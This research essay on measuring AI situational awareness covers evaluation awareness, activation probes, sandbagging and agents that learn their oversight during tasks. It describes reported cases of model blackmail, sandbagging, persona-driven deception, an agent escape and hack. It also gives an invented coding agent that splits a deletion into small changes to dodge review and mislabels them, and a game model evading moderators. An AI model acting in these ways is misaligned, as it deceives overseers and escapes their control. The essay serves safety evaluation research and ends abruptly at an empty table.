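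To explain self-location, Berglund and colleagues imagine Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, but he does not look for any until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. He could also know that he was in a hospital bed with a broken leg, and act on that by staying in bed, while failing every question about where Brad Pitt was. Similarly, a model that fails a quiz using only its name may still know its situation.

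This weakness in a quiz takes fairly little effort to fix, because the evaluator can ask about each fact under several descriptions and in both directions. It is probably less of a problem for well-known assistants, whose developers teach them their names. But the evaluator has to think of the description the model uses, which is harder if the model pieced it together from scattered documents.

### Noticing a test without mentioning it

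A model can also work out its situation from a prompt and say nothing about it. Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by having another model search the written reasoning for statements of that recognition. Using this method, Apollo Research found that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded. In 14.4%, it specifically reasoned that someone was testing its alignment, honesty or ethics. These figures are minimums because the search misses any recognition the model doesn't write down.

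Stated awareness can affect what a model does. Models took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo Research edited their reasoning to remove statements that they were being tested, and fewer when the edits added such statements. The effect may not be general, since Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which adding or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

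The GPT-5 results show how hard it is to detect the effect without editing the reasoning. GPT-5 stated awareness of an alignment test in only 7.2% of the samples with covert actions, half its overall rate. Apollo Research at first interpreted a pattern like this to mean that GPT-5 behaved better when it noticed a test. On reanalysis, the correlation between stated awareness and covert action across 3,110 samples was tiny (r = −0.05) and came from differences between the test environments. Within most environments, the correlation was not significant. In one, GPT-5 was more likely to act covertly when it had noticed the test, apparently because it thought harder about the ethical conflict in those samples.

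Apollo Research concluded that the correlation was no longer clear evidence that GPT-5 adjusted its behaviour to tests. It isn't evidence that GPT-5 didn't adjust, either. If GPT-5 had recognised the test just as often in the samples where it didn't say so, and behaved better because of it, comparing those samples with the ones where it did say so would show no difference.

The UK AI Security Institute compared what models mention with what they say when asked. Donnelly and colleagues report its figures, which come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6:

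| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned an evaluation unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model appears about a fifth as aware as the older one when measured by unprompted mentions, but nearly four times as aware when measured by its answers to direct questions. The questions revealed signs of awareness that a search of the reasoning would have missed, which is a point in favour of quizzes. However, a question can also prompt a model to consider something it had not thought about during the task, so the 45.5% could be higher or lower than the share of evaluations that Opus 4.6 recognised at the time.

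### Looking for recognition in the activations

Researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to find out what it recognised during the task itself. They often use a linear probe, which combines those numbers into a single score for something like how much a prompt looks like a test.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such probes for six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts that presented the user as a real person in one version and an AI evaluator in the other. They then tested the probes on new prompts, some from an honesty benchmark called MASK and some from real users. A probe's score was how often it ranked a MASK prompt as more test-like than a real user's prompt, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At the best layer, every model's probe scored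 above 0.7.

The models rarely mentioned what the probes detected. A second model graded 3,000 outputs from each model for signs of evaluation awareness and found none in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's score on a prompt also only weakly predicted whether the model would mention a test in its response. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than that of a randomly chosen direction in the activations.

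Heidari and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Steering towards "evaluation" made the models talk more about being tested. The average grade for such talk, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but by only about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The researchers did not measure whether steering changed anything else the models did. They also did not ask the models directly whether they were in a test, so the study shows that models can leave this unmentioned, but not whether they would fail a quiz question about it.

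In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measured how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's activations while it was still reading the scenario. The researchers then removed the directions for these and related words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

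In the unaltered runs, Sonnet 4.5 said 71% of the time that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. With the directions removed, it said so in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the altered runs it still refused, reasoning that blackmail was wrong regardless of its situation. This is good evidence that recognising a test can restrain a model, but it is not a clear example of unstated knowledge, because Sonnet 4.5 usually said in the unaltered runs that it was being tested.

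In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the auditor gave the model fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. Its activations at that point contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it took the results as an attempt to manipulate it, but its reply did not mention this. Gurnee and colleagues describe no experiment that removed those words in this case, so the link to the model's behaviour is their interpretation.

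### What makes information reportable

Gurnee and colleagues found these words with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over a thousand varied prompts. Reading the activations along these directions gives a list of words the model is ready to produce. The researchers use the name J-space for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can describe. This part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation.

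That small part largely determines what a model can report. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's internal representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part carried only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

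Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the rest of the model's processing to how a person's brain adjusts their posture without their noticing. Two experiments show what such processing can do.

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Although the researchers caused this mismatch artificially, it shows that what a model says about the language and how it writes can depend on different parts of the activations.

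The second experiment used text broken into lines of similar length. When Sonnet 4.5 continued the text, it broke lines at about the right length, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change the line breaks.

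A model can use information without having it in a form it can report, and a question can bring it into that form. Sonnet 4.5 gave the right line length when asked, so its knowledge of the length was not implicit in the strict sense, and a quiz would have found it. However, the researchers chose information that the model could report, so their results don't show how much of what affects a model's behaviour would be missing from its answers even under direct questioning.

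### Whether the model could plan with it

Even if the results of these activation studies are correct, a sceptic could doubt that they reveal knowledge of its situation that the model uses. A probe shows only that activations differ between two sets of prompts. That difference might reflect the length or style of the prompts, and the model might not use it.

It is reasonable to worry that a probe for evaluation awareness is detecting superficial differences between prompts instead. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test prompts differed from the users' prompts in topic, style and length, although they built the probe from closely matched pairs. They also cite Devbunova's (2026) warning that prompt format can explain some probe results. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, each prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make". That first word alone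 predicted whether their model would add its symbol, with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A probe that detected only the first word would therefore have looked like an excellent detector of evaluation awareness.

Probes can also miss recognition that affects behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol as a record of when their model had recognised a test, then checked whether three kinds of tool could predict it from the activations before it appeared. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance, the best linear probe had a median score of 0.66 across four datasets, the best version of the Jacobian lens scored 0.72, and a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about activations scored 0.63. On one of the datasets, none of them did better than chance. A probe that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a model noticed nothing, unless the model had come to produce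 the symbol out of habit, whether or not it recognised a test. The symbol's use varied with cues that a prompt was a test question, but not with signs that a request was meant to test the model's safety.

Steering answers part of the sceptic's objection, because it shows that a signal affects the model's output. When Donnelly and colleagues pushed their model's activations towards "evaluation", the symbol appeared in 41% of its replies to a set of harmful requests, up from 5%. Pushing towards "deployment" cut the rate to 0.2%. But a model that adds a symbol when its activations shift is doing what it was trained to do. It is not using the fact that it is being tested to choose a step towards a goal, which strategic action requires.

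The Jacobian lens results partly support the detection premise. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 90 problems with an unstated middle step. Swapping only the J-space part of that step changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping only the rest of the step did so in 28% of cases, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from feeding back into the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 was writing a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned rhyme word also changed the words leading up to it.

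If planning about tests works like these small problems, a model that can plan with a fact about its situation could generally also state that fact, so a well-designed quiz should have a good chance of detecting it. This is a reason to take low scores more seriously than the probe studies alone would suggest.

The argument has limits. A model may hold information in a form it can report and still leave it out of its answer. The contents of the J-space also depend on the task, so a model might work out that it is being tested while reading suspicious emails, but have no such information in its J-space when it answers a quiz. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their lens is incomplete and that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space altogether.

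A habit of that kind might not count as strategic action, but it would still weaken a safety case. If training has made a model more cautious whenever a prompt looks like a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is, even if the model cannot scheme.

The most direct way to find such a habit is to compare the model's behaviour across situations, rather than examine its answers or activations. Apollo Research has proposed building versions of the same environment that differ in how obviously they look like alignment tests. If nothing else differs and the model behaves differently between versions, it is using information about its situation, whatever its quiz score.

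## Answers shaped by training or by deliberate underperformance

A model can know something about itself, be able to say it, and still give a different answer on a quiz. The detection premise then fails even though the knowledge isn't implicit. Often this happens without any strategy by the model, because the developer may have trained it to describe itself in a fixed way, a company using it may have given it a human name and job, or the evaluator's answer key may be wrong. A model could also be getting answers wrong on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A low score can look the same in all of these cases.

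### Stock answers from training

Much of what a chat assistant says about itself comes from example conversations that its developer chose. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted phrases that assistants use to describe themselves in the training text of two families of small open models. "As an AI language model" never appeared in the Pile, a collection of text from before chat assistants were common, and appeared about 0.28 times per billion tokens in the newer Dolma collection. In the example conversations for the OLMo 2 models, it appeared roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens.

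Answers learned this way can depend heavily on the wording of the question. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 model "Are you conscious?", it said no in 23 of 25 samples. When she asked for one word with no hedging, it said no in 15 and yes in 9. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19. Leaving out the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, changed its self-descriptions more than any rewording did.

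These results show that a format instruction can reverse what a model says about itself. They don't show a model hiding something it knows, because nobody can mark answers about consciousness right or wrong. If a question about testing or deployment triggers a similar stock answer, the evaluator learns little about what the model knows. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so larger assistants may answer more consistently, but trained denial isn't limited to small models. DeTure (2026) measured it across 115 models and argues in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* that training rewards shape such self-reports more than the models' internal states do.

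### Personas and system prompts

Companies often assign a model a persona in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's first message. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open-weight models four questions about the source and limits of their expertise. The models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no persona or an ordinary AI-assistant one, but in 36.2% when they had a professional persona. The rate was 60.1% for a financial advisor and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon, and some models described surgical training they had never had.

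The models still had the knowledge. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. None of Diep's questions asked directly whether the model was an AI, and a quiz that did would probably get more correct answers. Even so, an evaluator who tests a model under a persona may mistake obedience to the persona for ignorance.

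A system prompt can also supply self-knowledge that the model lacks without it. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for programs that often leaves out the public product's system prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used APIs to ask GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, a leading question, and both answered Claude 2.0. The researchers also gave GPT-4o a word-association task with one line of system prompt stating its identity. When told it was ChatGPT, it linked "GPT" with words like "I" and "me", and "Gemini" with words like "they", on 98% of items. When told it was Gemini, it did so on 6%.

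In tests like these, the model really is unable to give its own name, but the released product's system prompt may supply it at the start of every conversation. An evaluator who wants to know what a deployed model can say about itself should therefore run the quiz both with and without that prompt. Other tests confirm that models' statements about their origin are unreliable. When models misnamed their developer under the adversarial prompts in *STEMMA* (2026), they mostly claimed to come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

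### Wrong answer keys and "I don't know"

One possible quiz question is when a model's training data ends, with the developer's published date as the correct answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared developers' dates with the models' own answers and with estimates based on which recent events each model knew. An estimate has two dates when the method found two points at which the model's knowledge changed sharply.

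| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Estimated from its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023 and August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Command R+ | July 2024 | January 2023 | May 2022 and February 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None given | September 2023 | July 2024 |

The first three models all answered wrongly by their developers' dates. But Command R+'s answer is within a month of the later estimate and 18 months earlier than its developer's date. The two dates can differ without either being wrong, because a developer's date describes the text the developer collected, while the estimate describes what the model retained. Paleka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model may know about events from a few months after its published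 cutoff.

Models also misjudge which facts they know. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation rates and share prices. They asked each model to pick the right value from a few options, and separately asked it to pick a value and say whether it knew the answer or was guessing. They measured accuracy mainly on the 1,340 facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's figure.

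GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of those 1,340 facts, but said it knew only 38% of the full set. When it said it didn't know a value, it still picked the right one 61% of the time, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. After the usual correction for guessing, it seems to have known nearly half of the facts it said it didn't know ((0.61 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.47). Most of this above-chance accuracy probably came from memory, since GPT-5 was right on 75% of these facts from the period its knowledge covered, but only 33% of later ones.

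A model that leans towards one number without being sure of it could still be honest in answering "I don't know". GPT-5's claims were also somewhat informative, since it was right on 95% of the facts it said it knew. But an evaluator who treated every "I don't know" as missing knowledge would badly underestimate what the model could use. The gap was even larger for share prices, where GPT-5 claimed to know 5% and got 59% right.

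Instructions can change how often a model claims to know something without changing what it knows. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only went from 76% to 75%. Other models claim to know more than they do. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of the facts but got only 36% right.

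### Question format and room to reason

Smaller changes in wording can also change the answers. Asking for a "prediction" instead of a "recalled" value raised how often GPT-4o claimed to know from 20% to 33%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 48% to 63%, but left GPT-5's rate almost unchanged. Some of the smallest models that Qian and colleagues tested often chose the first option whatever the question was, so the researchers instead scored those models by the probability they gave to each option.

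A model may also do better if it can reason before answering. In the study, GPT-5 could do this, but the researchers turned off reasoning mode for the two Qwen models. They didn't test any one model both ways, so their results don't show how much difference reasoning made. It probably matters little for a question like "Are you a language model?", but it could matter a great deal when the model has to notice that a company in an email doesn't exist, connect this with an odd date, and conclude that the email comes from a tester. A model that can reply only with a letter has to do all of these steps internally.

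Judgements about situational awareness also depend on how studies are scored. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for eight worrying properties. Their rating for situational awareness was the most sensitive to scoring. They judged it "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".

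### What researchers have shown about sandbagging

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models, when instructed to, could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical account of research on scheming, notes that the same models readily answered correctly under control instructions. The study therefore showed that models can underperform selectively, but gave little evidence of how often they would choose to. Also in 2024, other researchers reported that some models underperformed without being told to, in scenarios that gave them a reason.

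Psychologists have a test for people who feign memory loss, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to language models. Someone guessing at 100 two-option questions would get 35 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them.

The test failed to catch small language models that had been told to underperform, because they didn't avoid the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B mostly chose the same answer position. When four options are shuffled, a model that always picks the third will score about 25%, the same as random guessing. An evaluator could spot this by counting how often the model chose each position, but a more capable model could imitate both a normal spread of answers and a normal score.

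A larger exercise shows how hard deliberate underperformance is to detect when someone tries to hide it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the second team identified one sandbagging model but missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. One of the sandbagging models imitated the answers of a real, weaker model, and neither its answers nor its written reasoning revealed that it was underperforming.

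The first team trained the models to underperform, so the exercise doesn't show that a model would decide to sandbag. It is closer to the case of a dishonest developer. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without such training, though they offer no strong assurance of this. They also point out that a model can underperform by accident, without any self-knowledge, for instance when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability and only hides it.

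### The circularity problem

Balesni and colleagues describe three arguments a developer can make that a model isn't sandbagging: the model is unable to, monitoring would reveal the intention, or training has prevented it. The first argument is a natural one for a weak model, since deliberately failing a test takes some understanding of what the test is for. But they note that a developer can't use it when testing the model for the abilities that sandbagging requires.

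Self-knowledge is one of those abilities. To sandbag strategically, a model has to realise that someone is measuring it and that the result will affect what happens next. An evaluator who relied on inability to defend a low quiz score would have to argue as follows:

1. The model scored low, so it lacks self-knowledge.
2. The low score is reliable because the model wasn't sandbagging.
3. The model wasn't sandbagging because it lacks the self-knowledge to do so.

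The third step assumes what the first is supposed to establish. A model that knows nothing about its situation could get the same score as one that knows enough to hide its knowledge. The same gap can appear in arguments based on harder tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that Google DeepMind provided no proof that its model wasn't sandbagging.

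How much this weakens the evidence depends on how likely an able model is to sandbag. Suppose again that unable models score low 90% of the time, and that able models score low 10% of the time through honest mistakes. If 5% of able models also sandbagged, and always scored low when they did, able models would score low 14.5% of the time. A low score would still lower the chance that a model is able from 20% to about 4%. If half of able models sandbagged, they would score low 55% of the time as a group, and a low score would lower the chance only to about 13%. The circularity is therefore a small problem if there is independent reason to think sandbagging is rare. The quiz can't provide that reason because it doesn't measure what models tend to do.

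Monitoring a model's written reasoning can partly address this problem. If a model can plan to underperform only by writing the plan down, an evaluator can look for the plan in its reasoning. But if a quiz accepts only a letter, there is no reasoning to read. If the quiz allows reasoning, the evaluator also has to show that the model can't disguise the plan or keep it out of the text. The evaluator can test at least part of this without asking the model about itself, for example by checking how hard a puzzle it can solve without writing out any steps.

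### Trends across models

Another reply is that a weak model on a smooth capability trend is unlikely to be hiding much ability. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing a series of models at regular steps in general capability. If the first model is too weak to follow a simple plan in any domain, there is little reason to suspect it of sandbagging. If the next model is slightly more capable and scores slightly higher, its score is probably close to its true ability. A sudden drop or a plateau in scores would call for investigation.

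This avoids circular reasoning because the argument starts from evidence other than the quiz. It also makes sandbagging harder, since a model would have to estimate what score the evaluators expected and then produce it, and later models would have to keep the deception consistent. The reply is fairly convincing for a model that is clearly weak at everything.

The trend method is less convincing for more capable models, as the auditing exercise suggests. A model that can imitate a weaker one can produce believable scores and believable mistakes. If it copied its immediate predecessor, scores would level off instead of dropping, which might look like an ordinary slowdown. The exercise didn't fully test the method, however, because the detecting team had a weaker model for comparison but not a series of closely spaced ones.

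The method also requires that scores rise predictably and that the models differ only in size and computing power. Self-knowledge scores often don't meet these conditions. Diep found that models of similar size differed greatly in how often they acknowledged being an AI. In the study by Qian and colleagues, GPT-4o claimed to know a much smaller share of the facts than the far weaker Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5 claimed a larger share than GPT-4o. Developers also change, from one release to the next, how they train models to talk about themselves. A drop in scores could therefore come from a new stock answer, and a smooth rise from changes that happen to cancel out.

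### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Instead of trying to detect sandbagging, an evaluator can try to train it away. For a quiz, the procedure would go like this:

1. The evaluator divides the questions at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Working on a copy of the model, the evaluator fine-tunes it to give the correct answers to the training half.
3. The copy then answers the test half without further training.
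4. The evaluator compares its score on the test half before and after fine-tuning.

Suppose the original model habitually answers questions about oversight wrongly. Training penalises each of these wrong answers in the training half. To keep failing on the test half, the model would have to tell the two halves apart, and a random split leaves almost nothing to distinguish them. If the model already knows the answers, learning to give them is probably also easier than learning a new rule for when to withhold them.

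Multiple-choice quizzes suit this method because the test questions come from the same pool as the training questions and the model replies with one letter, so nothing it writes can make the test look different from the training. In a task with many steps, the model also reads its own earlier actions. If the training examples came from a person or a stronger model, those actions will differ in style from the examples. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model able to recognise its own writing might notice this and go back to underperforming.

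They also list other conditions. The model must not be able to resist the training by manipulating how it changes, an ability they think may be far beyond current systems. The training examples must be at least as good as the model's own best work, and must not push it away from an approach that suits it better. A quiz usually meets the quality condition because the evaluator knows the right answers, but if the answer key is wrong, fine-tuning teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

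The auditing exercise supports the method. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that test. One model's score rose by about 35 percentage points on the only test where it had been underperforming. But training that model on other tests didn't raise its score on this one, and training both models not to refuse requests didn't raise their scores either. These models may also have been easier to restore than a model that sandbags because of its own goals, since their makers had directly trained them to sandbag.

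### Teaching the facts instead of revealing them

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. In the same exercise, a harmless model gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions after training on one example. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the training example.

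Self-knowledge quizzes are especially prone to this problem because they often ask about the same facts in several ways. Suppose a quiz has ten questions on each of 100 facts, and the evaluator randomly splits the 1,000 questions into a training half and a test half. Each test question has about a 99.8% chance of sharing its fact with at least one training question. A model that had never known who developed it would learn this from the training half and answer correctly in the test half. The evaluator might then conclude that the model had been pretending not to know.

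The evaluator can reduce this risk by training the model on questions about 50 of the facts and testing it on the other 50. Training can then teach the answer format and overcome a habit of saying "I don't know" without giving away the facts in the test. The evaluator can also give the same training to a model that couldn't know those facts, such as one whose training data ends before the developer announced them. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them something, but if only the model under test improves, it probably had the knowledge already.

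Splitting by fact works less well for questions about whether a text comes from a test or from real use, because the answers depend on cues that recur across questions. During fine-tuning, a model that couldn't previously tell the difference might learn that a demand for a one-letter reply usually means a test. Its higher score would then reflect a real ability, but one it gained from the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned copy might recognise tests better than the model the developer plans to release.

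If the score stays low even after this training, that is much better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than a low score from a single run with a standard prompt. The training would have undone most stock answers and most sandbagging, and it might have taught the model the answers.

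## Acting strategically with little stored self-knowledge

Suppose an evaluator has ruled out stock answers and sandbagging, and a model doesn't know the answers to a quiz about its deployment. To conclude that the model can't act strategically, the evaluator still needs the necessity premise, that strategic action requires the self-knowledge the quiz asks about. This premise is weakest for agents. A quiz measures what a model knows before it starts a task, but the model needs the information when it acts. By then, an agent may have spent hours or days reading files, running programs and exchanging messages.

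### An agent that finds the answer during its task

In this invented example, a developer gives a coding agent 20 four-option questions about how a particular company will use it. One question is who checks the agent's changes to the company's code before they take effect. The agent has never seen any information about the company, so it guesses every answer and gets 5 right.

The company then asks the agent to make its automated software tests finish in under ten minutes. Speeding up the slow tests would be hard. Deleting 200 lines of them would be easy, but those tests catch real faults and the company's engineers would never agree to it. The agent proceeds as follows:

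1. While looking for the test settings, it opens a configuration file. Under the rules in the file, an engineer reviews any change of more than 40 lines from the account "build-helper", and shorter changes take effect automatically.
2. It checks which account it is using and finds that it is build-helper.
3. It works out that an engineer would see a 200-line deletion and reject it, but that nobody would look at a shorter one.
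4. It deletes the tests in five changes of 40 lines each and describes every change as tidying up.

The agent has planned around its overseers using a fact it learned during the task. If the developer repeated the quiz after step 2, the agent would get the question about review right. So an agent may need this knowledge by the time it acts, but not before it starts the task. A low score before the task shows only that the agent lacked the knowledge then.

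The agent could already understand a configuration file and predict what a reviewer would reject. It could also apply a rule about build-helper to its own next step, an ability called self-location. An agent without self-location might read the same file, remember the rule, and still delete all 200 lines at once.

An evaluator could better measure an agent's ability to act strategically on its situation by letting it explore a copy of its deployment before it answers the quiz. A low score would then suggest the agent had failed to find the information or to understand it. But the copy would need the same files, tools and records as the real deployment, and these change from week to week.

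### How a deployment supplies self-knowledge

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues against treating situational awareness as something a model either has or lacks. Training may give a model general knowledge of AI systems, evaluations and organisations, but more specific and useful knowledge can build up while people use it. Barrett and colleagues divide a deployed system into eleven components, including the software that assembles prompts, a memory store and a gateway to tools. They say Google DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model.

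The simplest source of information is the prompt. An operator usually tells an agent what its job is, which tools it can use and what it must not do. An employee may also paste in internal security documents or a description of the company's network. One of the review's objections is therefore that a model with no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because its prompt may contain the relevant information.

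An agent can learn from files and logs what the prompt leaves out, such as what its account has permission to do and which of its past actions set off an alert. Sometimes a deployment also gives the agent access. If the agent already has an administrator's password, for example, it doesn't have to work out who could give it one.

Memory lets an agent combine details from many sessions. On Monday it might learn that the company deletes its logs after a week, on Wednesday that one engineer reviews all its work, and on Friday that this engineer is about to go on holiday. Barrett and colleagues point out that no single interaction has to reveal enough to trigger monitoring. A single-session test can't detect knowledge that builds up this way.

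Agents can also get information from one another. In their review, published in April 2026, Barrett and colleagues warned that many copies of a model, each with limited access, could coordinate through shared resources and together have almost an administrator's control of a network. They weren't sure whether models could yet communicate this way, but agents in training at OpenAI did so the following month. According to OpenAI, an agent that needed a missing database file reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and left a note asking for it in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found notes of this kind the next day and began adding their own, and the store gradually became a message board.

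A developer controls much of what its model can read, so it could defend the necessity premise by claiming inability only for deployments that give the model little information about itself. This might work for a chat model without tools or memory, but it would be much harder for a coding agent, which has to read files to do its job.

### GamerFriend

The agent in the example still knew a lot about software and how companies review it. In the notes that separated self-knowledge from self-location, Kokotajlo imagined a model that knows far less but still acts on what it learns about itself.

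GamerFriend is a language model that chats with people while playing video games with them. Its creators removed facts about neural networks, language models and reward functions from its training data. It knows almost nothing about the company that made it, barely understands what a computer program is, and thinks "IRL" (in real life) is another game world. It would do very badly on any quiz about how language models work or how its developer trains them.

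The company then announces that it has changed GamerFriend's reward to favour longer conversations. A player mentions this during a game, and GamerFriend immediately becomes more talkative. It has not yet earned any reward under the new rule, so trial and error can't explain the change. GamerFriend applied what the player said about GamerFriend to itself. Through long experience with players, it has also learned to track what seems true separately from what it has to say to earn reward.

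GamerFriend wasn't scheming when it became more talkative, because the company wanted longer conversations and GamerFriend hid nothing. But suppose it earns more reward when its team wins, and a player mentions that moderators read any chat containing the word "cheat" and shut down copies that help people cheat. GamerFriend could keep helping players cheat and avoid using the word. It would then be evading oversight based on one sentence from a player, without knowing what a language model is.

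The GamerFriend thought experiment shows that a model could in principle act strategically with very little self-knowledge, but not that this is likely. A model that barely understands computers would probably be too limited to do much damage. Real models also tend to know a lot about AI, because their training text is full of discussion of it. The example is mainly a reason to doubt that a model needs the facts in a typical quiz to act strategically.

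### Harm without scheming

A developer might also conclude that a model that can't scheme can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues describe three scenarios in which an employee's mistake gives an agent at Google DeepMind too much access or too little supervision.

In one example, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox meant to be closed off from other systems, but gives it a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects credentials, sends them to an outside location and sets itself up beyond the company's control. The review lists cybersecurity skill and long-term planning as the required abilities.

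In another scenario, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of important servers. The change comes with a plausible summary and passes the automated checks, so a reviewer approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Google Cloud later fails for customers such as airlines, hospitals and payment companies. The assistant only needs to be able to write or modify code.

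The remaining scenario involves a tool that searches software for security flaws. A hurried security engineer gives it broad access, and one of its fixes passes the tests but introduces a subtle new weakness, which outsiders find and exploit widely. This scenario requires cybersecurity skill as well as the ability to write code.

In all three scenarios, the review classes situational awareness, like stealth and persuasion, as helpful but not necessary. Barrett and colleagues consider each scenario moderately plausible if the company adds no further safeguards.

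The reviewers were judging imagined events, and their judgements are more convincing for the coding assistant and the security tool than for the sandbox. Either of the first two could do the damage through an ordinary mistake. It is harder to see why an agent would establish itself outside the company without some idea of what it was leaving, though a badly worded task might lead it to.

The review also describes a slower route to harm, in which staff hand over more and more work to AI until they no longer understand their own systems well enough to intervene. This could happen even if the model were fully aligned with its developer. The model would strictly need only agency, the ability to carry out tasks on its own.

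None of this refutes the necessity premise, because the premise is about strategic action, and an assistant that makes a server less reliable by mistake isn't acting strategically. Barrett and colleagues think a model would probably need situational awareness to undermine safety systems deliberately, for example by loosening the scoring of a safety test so that a later model passes. But their scenarios show that a developer's successful argument about scheming would rule out only one way for a model to cause severe harm.

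### What OpenAI's agents knew in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents from many separate runs coordinated through a message board like the one that had appeared in May. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

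Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. The agents' written reasoning contradicts an early press account in Fortune (2026), which said that the AI didn't know it was hacking and might not have considered its work cheating.

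The table sets out what the agents believed about their situation, based on the same investigation.

| What agents believed | Where the belief came from | Whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
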